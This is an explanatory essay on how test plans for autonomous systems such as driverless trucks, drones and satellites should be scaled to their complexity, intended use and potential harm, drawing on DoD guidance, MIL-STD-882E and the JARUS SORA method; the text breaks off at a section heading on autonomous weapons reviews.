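# How a test plan for an autonomous system should change with the system's complexity and intended use

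## Autonomous systems, their complexity and their intended use

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions to carry out a task without continuous human control. Examples include self-driving trucks, undersea vehicles that search for mines, and software agents that repair code. Before people rely on such a system, someone has to judge whether it is safe and does its job. Most of the evidence comes from tests, which range from simulation and mathematical analysis to trials on a closed track and exercises with real users. Testers cannot run every test under every condition, so they choose which tests to run and under which conditions, and record these choices in a test plan.

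Test methods that suit one autonomous system can be wrong for another. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) ties the choice of methods, and the emphasis each receives, to a system's "complexity and intended use". Both terms are too broad to be of much use to a tester until they are broken down into more specific factors.

### The system and its components

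The Department of Defense uses "autonomy" to mean that people have delegated a task to a machine. Artificial intelligence is a means of carrying out that task. An AI component is a part of the system that perceives, predicts or decides, such as a target detector or a route planner. An autonomous system need not contain any machine learning. The department's example is a driverless ground vehicle. One component, trained on data, recognises objects in the camera images. Another plans the route from road databases and live traffic reports, and may consist entirely of hand-written rules. A third combines the two outputs and controls the brakes and steering.

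Testers use different measures for components and whole systems. For a component they use measures of performance, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector finds in a set of images, which they can take before anyone has a particular vehicle in mind. For the whole system they use measures of effectiveness, which only make sense within a mission, such as whether the cargo arrived, how late it was, and whether the vehicle endangered anyone on the way. A good score on the images does not show that the system will succeed in its mission, because an accurate detector may still be too slow for the software that works the brakes. Aircraft makers already test at both levels. They test flight controls as a subsystem and then keep testing them throughout the flight trials of the complete aircraft.

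The guidebook covers only systems that act physically, not business software or decision aids. But the distinction also applies to programs. A tester can measure how often a software agent's language model writes correct code, and separately measure whether the agent finishes the job without breaking anything else on the network.

The difference between autonomy and older automation is clearest in the operator's role. *A Holistic Look at Testing Autonomous Systems* (Scheidt, 2016), a talk from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, compares the operator of a remote-controlled vehicle to a pilot flying a plane, the operator of an automatic vehicle to a pilot setting an autopilot, and the operator of an autonomous vehicle to a commander briefing a pilot. The commander gives objectives and gets back a summary of the situation, and much of what the tester has to examine happens between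 those two steps.

### What a test plan contains and who uses it

A test plan lists the tests, their order, the conditions and sample size of each, and the decisions the results will inform. American defence programmes set it out in a Test and Evaluation Master Plan. Tailoring a plan means adding, dropping or reweighting tests to suit a particular system and use.

Several groups use test results for different purposes. Engineers look for faults to fix, programme managers decide whether to pay for the next stage, certifying officials decide whether to approve the system, and commanders and operators need to know when they can rely on it. For weapons that fall under Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, senior officials also hold one review before formal development and another before fielding. The Department of Defense wants testers to give all these readers a map of the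 conditions in which the system works, those in which it fails, and those in which nobody yet knows whether it works, which are the easiest to leave out.

Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check the design against its requirements. In *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the US Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate and Sparrow (2018) divide this testing into characterisation (how the system is behaving), diagnosis (why it is misbehaving) and certification (whether it has reached an interim goal). Each needs different measurements under different conditions, and they say that expecting one test event to serve all three is a common error. If a warning system sometimes fails to report a certain threat, for example, the sensors may have missed it, or the software may have misidentified it, classed it as unimportant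 or withheld the report. A pass-or-fail trial would record the failure but not its cause, so a plan that has to support diagnosis needs instruments inside the software.

In operational testing, real users operate the system in realistic missions to judge whether it is fit for use. Traditionally, a few missions can be enough because operational testing assumes that developmental testing has already covered the intended range of conditions. Testers of fighter aircraft, for instance, have needed only mock combats of one against one, two against two and two against four. Tate and Sparrow doubt that so few missions will be enough for autonomous systems, since developmental testing may not be able to cover the range of conditions and nobody knows how to choose a few missions that represent the rest.

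Separate organizations have also run the two activities. Ferreira, Valerdi and colleagues (2010), in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation*, describe one US Army command for developmental tests and another for operational tests. The Department of Defense now wants testing to run as a continuum from early research to use in the field, largely because developers may change the software every week or even every day. This changes the timing of tests more than their purpose. A test to find faults still needs a different design from a test of whether soldiers can complete a mission, even when both happen in the same week.

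An assurance argument connects the test results to a decision. It is a structured case that a stated claim about a system holds for a stated use, together with the evidence and assumptions behind it. Engineers also call it an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim concerns only safety.

### Complexity

For a tester, a system's complexity is the number of interacting components, decisions, other actors and environmental conditions that affect what it does. Each added condition multiplies the number of possible situations, so ten conditions with five settings each give nearly ten million combinations. Makers of car tyres face the same growth, but they know from physics which conditions matter and can infer how a tyre will perform in most combinations from a few well-chosen tests. Tate and Sparrow point out that no comparable theory exists for autonomous systems, so a tester cannot assume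 that a system that behaves well under two sets of conditions will also behave well under conditions between them.

An autonomous system's complexity depends partly on how many AI components it has. The Department of Defense describes a range from systems with a single component to platforms with dozens of interdependent ones. Coupling, meaning how strongly one component's output affects another's behaviour, probably matters more than the count. Ten components that hardly affect one another can be treated as ten small problems, but if even three feed each other, a slight delay or a noisy sensor reading can lead to a bad decision further along. Coupling also produces emergent behaviour, which engineers could hardly have predicted from the parts. Traffic gridlock is an everyday example, because no driver intends it and studying a single driver would not reveal it. Ferreira and colleagues note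 that the difficulty grows again when several systems at different stages of maturity have to work together.

Breadth of decisions is the number of courses of action the software may choose among without human approval. A delivery vehicle that may only select one of three roads has far less breadth than one that may also leave the road, abandon the delivery or direct other vehicles. The Department of Defense asks those who write requirements to list each decision the platform must make, the knowledge it requires, the criteria for grading it and the conditions under which the platform will make it. Testers can use this list to quantify breadth.

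The environment contributes weather, terrain, light, temperature and radio interference, and the speed at which they change. People and other machines are harder to deal with because they respond to what the system does. Adversaries are harder still because, unlike fog, they will change once the system has learned to cope with them. Scheidt goes as far as to call statistical analysis of trials under adversarial conditions invalid without an accurate model of how the adversary thinks. By that strict standard, a high success rate against one scripted opponent is little evidence of how the system would perform against another.

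An autonomous system can also change after release. Some learned components are frozen once training ends, but others keep learning from new data in use and may pick up what Tate and Sparrow call a "bad habit" after passing every test. Developers can also change a frozen component by releasing an update. In both cases, the system in service may no longer be the one the testers examined.

### Intended use

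Intended use is the mission, setting, users and human supervision for which the system is to be approved. The mission comes first because it determines what counts as success, and measures of effectiveness depend on that definition.

Operating conditions are the stated range of conditions in which the system should work, which road-vehicle standards call the operational design domain. They affect both the system's complexity and its use. An owner who limits a vehicle to dry roads in daylight, for example, narrows its use and also reduces the variety of conditions that testers must cover. But the limit only works if people keep to it. The Defense Science Board is a committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) says that troops often first learned to use unmanned systems in combat, and that they used many of them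 in ways the developers had not anticipated.

The human role has three standard forms. With a human in the loop, the system recommends actions and a person approves or rejects them. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without oversight. A system may switch between these forms during a single trip. The Department of Defense imagines a ground vehicle that drives alone on clear roads but pulls over at roadworks and asks a remote operator to steer it through. A test plan for that vehicle has to cover driving with and without the operator, the handovers, and requests for help that go unanswered.

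Assigning a human supervisor to an autonomous system may not make it much safer. In missile defence, the operator can have too little time to do anything useful and may simply trust the machine. Scheidt suggests comparing the time until a fault causes mission failure with the time a person would need to resolve it. If failure would come first, the software has to handle the fault without human help, and testers should assume that no one will intervene.

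When a system replaces people, it also takes on duties that no one used to test for. An army does not test whether a rifle will ever shoot a civilian, because it relies on the screening and training of soldiers to prevent that. Tate and Sparrow use this example to show how much restraint must be designed into the system once software, rather than a person, makes the choice. The tester then needs evidence that something will not happen, which is much harder to get than evidence that a marksman can hit a target.

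The last part of intended use is the consequence of failure: who or what it harms, how badly, and whether anyone can undo the damage. A system's complexity is a poor guide to this consequence. For example, a patient may die if a hospital cart carrying blood for transfusion stalls at the wrong moment, even if the cart is very simple, with a single obstacle detector and one fixed corridor to follow. A survey robot with dozens of learned components is far more complex, but if it fails while exploring an abandoned mine with nobody inside, its owner loses only the robot.

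### The dispute over a single "level of autonomy"

ALFUS, which a working group sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began in 2003, is the best-known attempt to combine all of this into one number. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out metrics along three axes: mission complexity, environmental complexity and human independence. Mission complexity, for instance, includes tactical behaviour, collaboration, planning and situational awareness. RoboticLab's teaching page *Autonomy levels* describes ALFUS as a model for combining several test metrics into a level of autonomy, not as a test. Regulators could attach different rules to different levels, and mission planners could use a level to predict what an unfamiliar system can do.

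The Defense Science Board reviewed many of the defence-funded studies on levels of autonomy and recommended that the department stop using such levels. The board objected that they direct attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together. They also imply distinct steps of machine intelligence, although delegation in practice runs along a continuum. Finally, they suggest that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission, but a system can be at several levels at once, with a person approving one function while the software handles another alone. The board instead proposed examining a design from three views: how people at each rank share the thinking with the machine, how that division shifts between phases of a mission, and what each design choice gives up, such as resilience to surprises in exchange for the best result in familiar situations.

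The board was writing mainly about design. Scheidt applied the criticism to testing and stated that measuring the level of autonomy "is not useful". He argues that autonomy consists of decisions, so testers should measure decisions, given the physical machine and the conditions at the time. Operators need the results to show how mission capability varies with operating conditions, which a single number cannot do.

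These objections apply more to the combined level than to the ALFUS axes. Huang and colleagues had already renamed their central concept "contextual autonomous capability" and listed the overlap among the axes and the weighting of the metrics among the framework's issues. A tester has to ask about mission, environment and human independence, but combining them into one rating can hide differences that matter for testing. A simple errand with no supervision in a calm setting and a complex mission under close supervision in rough country could get similar ratings, yet the first calls for tests of what happens when no one is there to help and the second for tests of teamwork and terrain. The combined rating also wouldn't show that the hospital cart can kill someone. A test planner is better off keeping the separate ratings and discarding the total.

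## The case for combining many kinds of test and weighting them to the system

After rating a system's mission, environment and supervision separately, a planner must turn those ratings into tests. Scheidt argued in his 2016 talk that planners should combine many kinds of test, because each kind misses faults that another can find, and should weight each kind to suit the system. The Department of Defense based the "end-to-end" test process in its 2025 guidebook on the same idea and refers readers to his talk for more detail.

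Scheidt took his sequence of tests from Christoph Torens, who researches the testing of autonomous aircraft. The sequence begins with mathematical proofs about the algorithm and checks of the code. Engineers then test single units of software, run the complete software in a simulation, connect real hardware to the simulation, and finally fly the aircraft.

*Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) had already explained why the flights alone are not enough. With a mature military platform, testers can use statistical methods to pick a small set of live trials that represents the rest. But an autonomous system works out its response during operation, and a table listing the correct response to every condition would be too large to write. Scheidt and colleagues therefore judge a system by its effect on the operator's goals rather than by whether it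 took a particular action. They treat trials with real hardware as only one part of the evidence.

### Eleven methods and what each can show

The Department of Defense lists eleven test methods, which a driverless supply truck can illustrate. Engineers do model-based requirements analysis before the software is built. They model the truck and its mission, using the performance they expect, and calculate whether the truck would be useful. They might find that a detector's 50-metre range is too short for a truck that needs 70 metres to stop. The analysis cannot show whether anyone will be able to build a better detector.

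Simulation-based functional testing runs the software in an entirely simulated world, usually much faster than real time. The department expects it to cover as many as trillions of scenarios. But it can reveal only failures caused by something in the model, so a simulation that doesn't include mud will never show the truck getting stuck in mud. Some decision software also works properly only at normal speed, so speeding up the simulation makes its results less realistic.

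In context-independent testing, a program examines the source code for inputs that would make the software do something unacceptable, whether or not a mission is likely to produce them. This can expose a fault that no scenario writer thought of, such as a truck that accelerates when a sensor reports a negative distance, but it doesn't show how often such an input would occur. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, list a related technique for self-driving cars called fault injection, in which testers introduce faults as an accelerated stress test.

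Formal analysis uses mathematical proof instead of trials. If engineers describe the route planner and its map precisely enough, they may be able to prove that it never picks a closed road. The proof covers every case in the description, including cases nobody would have thought to simulate, but the planner could still pick a closed road if the map is wrong. The department warns that formal analysis can become very expensive for large systems and may not suit complicated interactions with the physical world.

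Processor-in-the-loop testing moves the software onto the computer the truck will carry and connects it to a real-time simulation. This checks timing, because a correct decision to brake may come half a second too late on a slower processor. Operator-in-the-loop testing then adds people at simulated controls to find out how they work with the software and whether they trust it too much or too little. The rest of the truck and its surroundings are still simulated.

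In live-virtual-constructive testing, a real vehicle operates among simulated ones, some with human operators and others controlled by software. Scheidt and colleagues tried this with a small drone at the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center. Onboard equipment gave the drone's software artificial sensor data about the simulated vehicles, while a separate monitor took over if the drone broke a safety rule. The team planned flights that would make the drone break the rules, for example by coming too close to a real vehicle. The monitor steered the drone away while the drone kept interacting with the simulated vehicles. These flights are good evidence that the test equipment works, but the team reported no comparison with ordinary flight testing to show that this method finds more faults. The simulated vehicles also reached the software as data, so the drone's own sensors never had to detect them.

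In live developmental testing, the test team runs the truck on a closed track and controls everything it meets. The sensors, brakes and ground are real, but the team can run only a small number of situations and has to think of them in advance. Operational testing, in which soldiers take the truck on an exercise, comes closest to real use, but it is slow and expensive.

The last two methods are not tests in the ordinary sense. Runtime assurance is an onboard monitor, like the one at Aberdeen, that overrides unsafe actions during a mission. Assurance aggregation combines the results of the other methods into the assurance argument but adds no evidence of its own. In 2016, Scheidt still listed how to combine field experience, experiments and proofs as "required research".

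### Completeness and accuracy

Testers have to combine methods because live trials alone could never cover the possible conditions. Ten factors with five settings each produce 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations, which would take more than 1,100 years of continuous testing at one hour per trial. A simulator running a thousand cases a second would finish in under three hours. The Department of Defense estimates that a real system could face billions to trillions of combinations, and a trillion would take even that simulator more than 30 years.

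The department describes the choice of test methods as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Large-sample tests, which include fast simulation, context-independent testing and formal analysis of algorithms, cover many conditions by simplifying them. High-fidelity tests, such as operational testing, are accurate but can cover very few conditions. The department's solution is to use large-sample tests for coverage and high-fidelity tests to check that the large-sample results can be trusted.

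Some tests fall between the two extremes. An aircraft programme can test its software in simulation, then on a small drone, then on a stand-in fighter aircraft, before flying it on the aircraft that will go into service. Each step costs more but reproduces more of the conditions the software will meet in service.

How much a simulation can leave out depends on the component being tested. Scheidt's rule is that the simulation must be at least as detailed as the world model the vehicle's software uses. Planning software usually works with simplified objects, such as roads and positions, so he recommends low-fidelity simulation for it. By the same rule, a learned component that takes in raw camera images needs a much more detailed simulation, because small details of light and texture can change its output. The supply truck's tester can check the route planner with a simple map and moving dots,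 but needs real or very realistic images for the pedestrian detector.

### The test cycle

The Department of Defense arranges cheap and costly tests in a cycle that starts small. For the truck, the cycle might begin with the pedestrian detector and its camera:

1. Testers run the detector on a large batch of images that vary in distance, light and weather.
2. They look for the boundary of its performance, where a small change in conditions makes a large difference to the result. Suppose that in rain the detector finds nearly every pedestrian within 40 metres and almost none beyond 80.
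3. They drop the conditions where they already know the result. More tests at 10 or 120 metres would add little.
4. They run a few high-fidelity tests between 40 and 80 metres, with the real camera in real rain.
5. They compare these results with the large batch. If the two disagree, they look for the wrong assumption in the model, correct it and run the large batch again.
6. They add another component or a wider range of operating conditions, and repeat the cycle.

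Later rounds test all the perception components together, then the whole truck, and then a convoy. Testers use the results of each round to set the starting conditions for the next, so they should reach the expensive full-system trials with few open questions.

Results near a boundary often vary from run to run, so the high-fidelity tests need to be repeated. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) describes a search in a driving simulator for pairs of neighbouring states where the car can recover from one but not the other. Recovery meant keeping the car in its lane for at least 12.5 seconds. Whenever the search found a pair, the researchers ran the driving software from each state three more times, because two states that close together can easily swap results.

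Dropping conditions is probably the riskiest step of the cycle. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a low-fidelity simulator can disagree with a high-fidelity one. It may show a failure that the high-fidelity simulator does not confirm, which wastes the testers' time. It may also show a safe result where the high-fidelity simulator shows a failure, and testers who trust that result will drop the condition and miss the fault. Concentrating high-fidelity tests on the uncertain conditions doesn't protect against this second mistake, because the low-fidelity results give no sign of uncertainty. A sensible precaution is to run some high-fidelity tests on a random sample of conditions that the system seemed to handle easily.

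Sorokin and colleagues ran a sample of driving scenarios in two simulators, one more accurate and the other needing less computing, and trained a classifier to predict where the two would agree. Their search for failures then used the less accurate simulator where it expected agreement and the more accurate one everywhere else. Across two driving systems and three scenarios, it found on average 2.1 times more confirmed failures than a search that used only the accurate simulator, with 31% fewer accurate runs. This is good evidence for mixing tests that need little computing with ones that need more, although "confirmed" means that the accurate simulator reproduced the failure, and nobody checked it on a road. The researchers also tried a version that picked the simulator at random, and concluded from the comparison that the gains came from predicting agreement rather than from simply having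 two simulators. This suggests that test planners benefit more from knowing where to use each kind of test than from having many kinds.

### Choosing the conditions

Testers can rarely run every combination, even in simulation, so they have to choose which ones to run. The simplest method is random selection, which Scheidt says gives even coverage and fair comparisons between systems but is inefficient.

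Combinatorial testing is useful when a failure depends on only a few conditions at once, such as rain together with a low sun. Testers cover every combination of settings for each pair of factors, rather than every combination of all the factors. Ten factors with five settings each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, for a total of 1,125. One test covers 45 of these, one for each pair, so a plan needs at least 25 tests to cover them all.

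A simple construction covers every pair of settings for any two factors in 45 tests instead of 9,765,625. The tester numbers each factor's settings from 0 to 4 and divides the factors into two groups of five, with positions 0 to 4 in each group. For every choice of two numbers *x* and *y* from 0 to 4, the tester runs one test in which the factor at position *m* in each group is set to the remainder when *mx* + *y* is divided by 5. These 25 tests cover all combinations for any two factors at different positions. Factors at the same position in the two groups always get equal settings, so the tester runs 20 more tests to cover the unequal pairs, giving the whole first group one setting and the whole second group a different one.

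*Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) calls such a set of tests a covering array and notes that its size grows only logarithmically with the number of factors. But an array that covers only pairs may miss a failure that needs three conditions together, and covering all triples in the same example takes at least 125 tests. The testers also have to know the relevant factors in advance and divide continuous quantities, such as distance, into a few levels. When a test fails, the array may not show which combination caused the failure.

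Genetic algorithms "breed" new test cases from the earlier ones that came closest to failure. Scheidt describes them as a highly efficient but unpredictable way to approximate a system's limits.

Criticality-based selection chooses tests by using Scheidt's comparison of failure time with human response time. His rule is to test every fault that has a solution but leaves a human no time to act, such as one that would crash a drone in two seconds when its operator would need ten to respond. He leaves out faults with no solution, presumably because even an ideal controller would fail on them. The plan should still record these faults, because whoever approves the drone needs to know about them.

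This rule makes the choice of tests depend on the intended use. If an owner stops supervising the drone, nobody will resolve any fault in time, so every solvable fault that could end the mission belongs in the test set. The drone then needs more tests even though it is no more complex.

Scheidt reported that in one demonstration, 4.17 seconds of testing covered all combinations of failures that could cause a catastrophe within one second. The testing could only cover combinations in the model, so it would miss any kind of failure that the engineers left out.

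Scheidt also compared the selection methods on a single problem. Random selection had 13% "exploration", covering arrays for pairs, triples and groups of four had 3%, 6% and 13%, and criticality-based selection had 6%. Exploration seems to mean the share of all possible tests that each method ran. If so, the percentages measure how many tests each method used, but Scheidt didn't report how many faults each one found. The problem was probably also small, because these percentages are far higher than in the ten-factor example, where the 45 tests make up only about 0.0005% of the combinations. The comparison shows that testers can select far fewer tests than they might at random, but not which method is best.

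Testers of self-driving cars also concentrate on short, critical scenarios, which they run in simulation or on a closed course. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists several ways to obtain them, including recordings of real traffic, hand-written rules, machine learning that looks for unusual cases, and random disruption of the car's operation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) describes critical cases that push a car to its limits by maximising risk within its operating conditions. Such cases are useful for finding faults, but they do not measure how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic, where most situations are much easier.

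### From one component to a team of platforms

The Department of Defense doesn't prescribe a mix of tests for each kind of system, but the reasoning behind its process implies how the mix should change. If a system has only one AI component, testers can do most of their work on that component. For the hospital cart that carries blood along a fixed corridor, they could run the obstacle detector on a large batch of corridor images, prove that the simple stopping logic is correct, and then drive the cart along the corridor. Live trials can cover a good share of the conditions in a single corridor because there are so few. A detailed simulation of the whole hospital would probably cost more than it was worth.

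When a system has dozens of interdependent components, testers have to put more of their effort into testing them together. Lanus and colleagues give the example of a satellite whose bought-in control software isn't designed for the range of values that one of its sensors produces. Both parts might pass their own tests, yet the software could crash once engineers connect them. Processor-in-the-loop testing also becomes more important, because many components may share one computer and small delays add up. Live trials of the complete platform cost more and cover a smaller share of the possible conditions, so testers depend more on simulation to decide which trials are worth running. The department warns that integration tests may still miss some effects that appear in realistic use.

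In a team, each platform is a component of a larger system. Lanus and colleagues imagine a group of satellites that search for targets together. Testers would have to vary conditions inside each satellite, such as a damaged sensor, and conditions across the group, such as the satellites' positions, storms below them and lost contact with the ground. The number of possible tests grows exponentially with the number of satellites, so testers will have to run most of them in simulation. They can then test one or two real platforms with simulated teammates.

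*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) is a test roadmap from the Institute for Defense Analyses. It says testers have to confirm that intended group behaviour, such as teamwork, works as planned, and also look for harmful behaviour that nobody intended. Porter and colleagues say this takes live tests as well as simulated ones, and propose holding them at a regular joint exercise. Their advice makes sense because a simulation of a team depends on assumptions about how the platforms affect one another, and testers don't yet know those effects.

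Intended use can change the mix of tests even when the system's complexity stays the same. A survey robot that works alone in an abandoned mine needs little testing with operators. If a rescue team wants to work alongside the same robot, it is essential to test how people understand and direct it. If an army wants to use it near an enemy, the plan also needs adversarial tests, in which testers repeatedly probe for weaknesses.

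### The lack of a rule for the mix

This approach leaves a lot to the planner's judgement. The Department of Defense tells testers to select the methods best suited to their system, but gives no rule for how much of each to use. Two competent teams could write very different plans for the same truck, and a programme short of money could drop an expensive exercise and justify the cut as tailoring. The guidebook comes closest to a rule in a table that matches 29 methods and practices with 15 problems. For the problem of covering enough conditions, the table marks more than half of the methods, so it does little to narrow the choice.

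The department also admits that the process is complex and needs considerable expertise, time, staff and equipment. It does not claim that its methods are enough to guarantee success. It expects fewer late fixes and failures to save more than the process costs, but gives no figures. The 31% reduction that Sorokin and colleagues achieved is encouraging, but it covers only the choice between two simulators, not a whole test programme.

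A supporter could reply that no fixed mix would suit both a hospital cart and a group of satellites. The test cycle does offer a rule for choosing the next test, which is to run the one that should resolve the most uncertainty for its cost. A team that wanted to drop the expensive exercise would have to show that earlier results had already answered the questions behind it. Nobody could honestly promise that testing is sufficient when there are trillions of combinations. For systems that are too dangerous to test live and too difficult to simulate credibly, Porter and colleagues recommend starting with the least risky functions under supervision.

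The reply is convincing about which test to run next, but much less convincing about when to stop. Some uncertainty will always remain, and how much is acceptable depends on what could go wrong. A planner who looked only at uncertainty would give an untested corner of an empty mine the same attention as an untested corner of a hospital corridor. The department suggests weighing mission risk along with cost and schedule when choosing live tests, but doesn't say how much weight that risk should get.

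## The case for setting test effort by the harm a failure could cause

Many safety engineers base the amount of evidence a system needs on the harm it could do rather than on its complexity. They reason that a simple machine that can kill someone needs stronger evidence than a complex one that can only wreck itself. To set the requirement in advance, an engineer works out how bad a failure could be and what might prevent it, then looks up the corresponding class in a table. The class sets the level of rigour, which is the amount and depth of checking that a standard demands.

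The test cycle sets no such minimum. With a table, two teams assessing the same supply truck should arrive at the same class, so an official can compare their plans. Programme managers who wanted to cut an expensive exercise would have to argue that the truck can't badly hurt anyone. Outsiders can check that claim more easily than a claim that earlier tests have answered the important questions.

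### Software control and severity in MIL-STD-882

Under MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard (2012, amended 2023), engineers rate a hardware hazard by the severity and probability of the accident it could cause. They rarely have a usable probability for software, because past failure rates reveal little about a newly written function. For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control the software has over dangerous equipment.

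The engineer first rates how severe an accident could be. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss at least one day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything less is negligible. The four categories also cover environmental damage.

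The engineer then picks one of five control categories and reads the software criticality index from a matrix:

| Degree of software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing can detect the problem and intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant and fault-tolerant: something else must complete each command, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
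| Influential: the software only informs an operator, who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and software assessed at index 5 requires no further safety work.

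If the hospital cart that carries blood stalls, a patient could die, so the accident is catastrophic. The cart's software gets index 1 even if the staff have time to notice and fetch the blood themselves. If the robot that surveys an empty mine costs $400,000, its loss is marginal. Its software gets index 3, although the robot has dozens of learned components and nobody supervises it.

Where someone could die, the matrix also assigns index 1 to both autonomous and semi-autonomous software, so having an operator watch doesn't reduce the work. The index falls to 2 only when several independent safeguards cover each hazard. This is sensible because operators often have too little time to act.

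A programme can leave required tasks undone, but it has to record the omission as a risk, which is high at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 and low at index 4. The programme manager must either pay for the work or ask someone with enough authority to accept the risk. For a high risk, that person is the acquisition chief of the military service or agency concerned.

The standard gives no sample size for "in-depth" testing. Two teams with the same index would have to do the same kinds of analysis, but one could run fifty trials and the other five thousand, so their results might not be equally strong.

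### Ground risk and air risk in the JARUS drone method

JARUS, a group of aviation authorities from many countries, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but don't need full aircraft certification. JARUS published version 2.5 in 2024. SORA classifies the planned flight rather than the aircraft, so the same drone can need very different evidence in different places.

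Suppose a drone is 0.9 metres across and has a top speed of 20 metres per second. It flies out of its pilot's sight, below 500 feet and in uncontrolled airspace. One operator wants to fly it over a fenced site in open country, and another over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre.

Each operator first describes the flight and finds its ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. For a drone of this size, the class is 1 over ground the operator keeps clear of outsiders. It is 2 where there are fewer than five people per square kilometre, and rises by one each time that limit increases tenfold. The town has between 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre, so its class is 5. A drone three metres across would get class 6 over the same town.

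The operators may then reduce the ground risk class with measures such as a parachute. In this example neither does.

The next step is to assign an air risk class, which rates the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft from a (very low) to d (high). Low flights in uncontrolled airspace start in class b over the countryside and class c over a town. The class also sets a target for the equipment and procedures that keep the drone away from other aircraft. In class b, the collision risk with these measures must be at most 66% of the risk without them, and in class c at most 33%.

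A second table combines the two classes into an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how robust the evidence must be for each of 17 safety objectives. At low robustness, the operator can usually just declare that the drone or crew meets the objective. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, such as test results, and high robustness requires an independent body to check the claim.

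| | Fenced site in open country | Town |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 1 | 5 |
| Air risk class | b | c |
| Assurance level | II | IV |
| Robustness: operating procedures | Medium | High |
| Robustness: safe and reliable design | Not required | Medium |
| Robustness: automatic protection against pilot error | Not required | Medium |
| Robustness: design for bad weather | Not required | High |
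| Robustness: crew training | Low | Medium |

The operator of the fenced site must show that the emergency procedures work, using flight tests or a simulation proven to be valid. For the town, the flight tests must also cover everything the drone may do in flight, or be shown to be harsher than normal use, and an independent body must validate the tests. The town operator also needs a safety assessment of how the drone detects and handles its own failures, and evidence that it can cope with bad weather. The drone and its software are identical in both cases, so the extra work comes entirely from the intended use.

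A very well-proven parachute could lower the town's ground risk class from 5 to 3, but it would not necessarily reduce the work, because air risk class c requires at least level IV whatever the ground risk. To get down to level II, the operator would also have to show that air traffic is light enough to justify class b. A fenced site in the middle of the town would also start at level IV because of air risk class c.

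A fence also can't stop a drone from flying away, so SORA has a separate containment step that requires evidence that the drone will stay in its planned area. The requirement depends on who lives nearby and on the drone's size, speed and assurance level. Even a flight over empty ground may need strong evidence of containment if there is a crowd beyond the fence.

### How the Pentagon scopes operational tests

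The US military uses a less mechanical scheme for operational testing. The Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024), or Manual 5000.100, requires planners to make two assessments before they decide the scope of testing.

The "risk-based level of test" determines how much independent testing a decision needs and how much testers can reuse from earlier trials. The Department of Defense lists nine example factors for setting this level but does not weight them. The list begins with system complexity and ends with sensitivity to failure. The other seven factors concern the programme and its earlier testing, including the quality of the requirements, the contractor's support and the realism of the test environment. Harm is therefore only one of several considerations, and two teams could set different levels for the same system without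 breaking a rule.

The "mission-based risk assessment" starts with the unit that will use the system, the terrain and climate it will work in, and the enemy it will face. Analysts work out how threats, including attacks on AI components, could defeat the mission, alone or together, and testers concentrate on the most serious weaknesses. The assessment covers harms that a planner would miss by using only the accident table in MIL-STD-882. For example, if an enemy jams a supply truck's sensors and the truck stops safely at the roadside, there has been no accident, but the soldiers waiting for ammunition may be in serious trouble.

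Requiring approval makes the amount of testing harder to reduce through negotiation. For programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list, operational testing can't begin until the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test strategy and its projected funding. This protection depends on the Director's judgement, whereas MIL-STD-882 sets a written minimum.

Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), applies both assessments to autonomous systems and systems that use AI. It also requires work that neither MIL-STD-882 nor SORA spells out. Testers must consider each AI model in a system and the models' combined outcomes. They must keep a test dataset that the developers never see, with both unfamiliar examples and ones that resemble the training data. For the supply truck, testers would run the pedestrian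 detector on hidden images, then test how its mistakes affect the route planner and brakes. They must also evaluate the consequences of possible errors, which gives harm more prominence in the plan than the first assessment did.

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled by people. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, generative AI, and "other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense says it will update the manual when test procedures for these methods mature. Until then, a drone that learned its manoeuvres by trial and error, or a software agent built on a language model, still needs a test strategy under the general rules, but has no rules written for its kind of AI. Although the manual excludes generative AI, it tells planners to account for "hallucinations", which it defines as a fault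 in generated content.

Both manuals were still in force and unchanged on 11 July 2026, according to *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the renamed Department of War. However, the office that issued them has lost much of its staff.

### The two reviews of autonomous weapons

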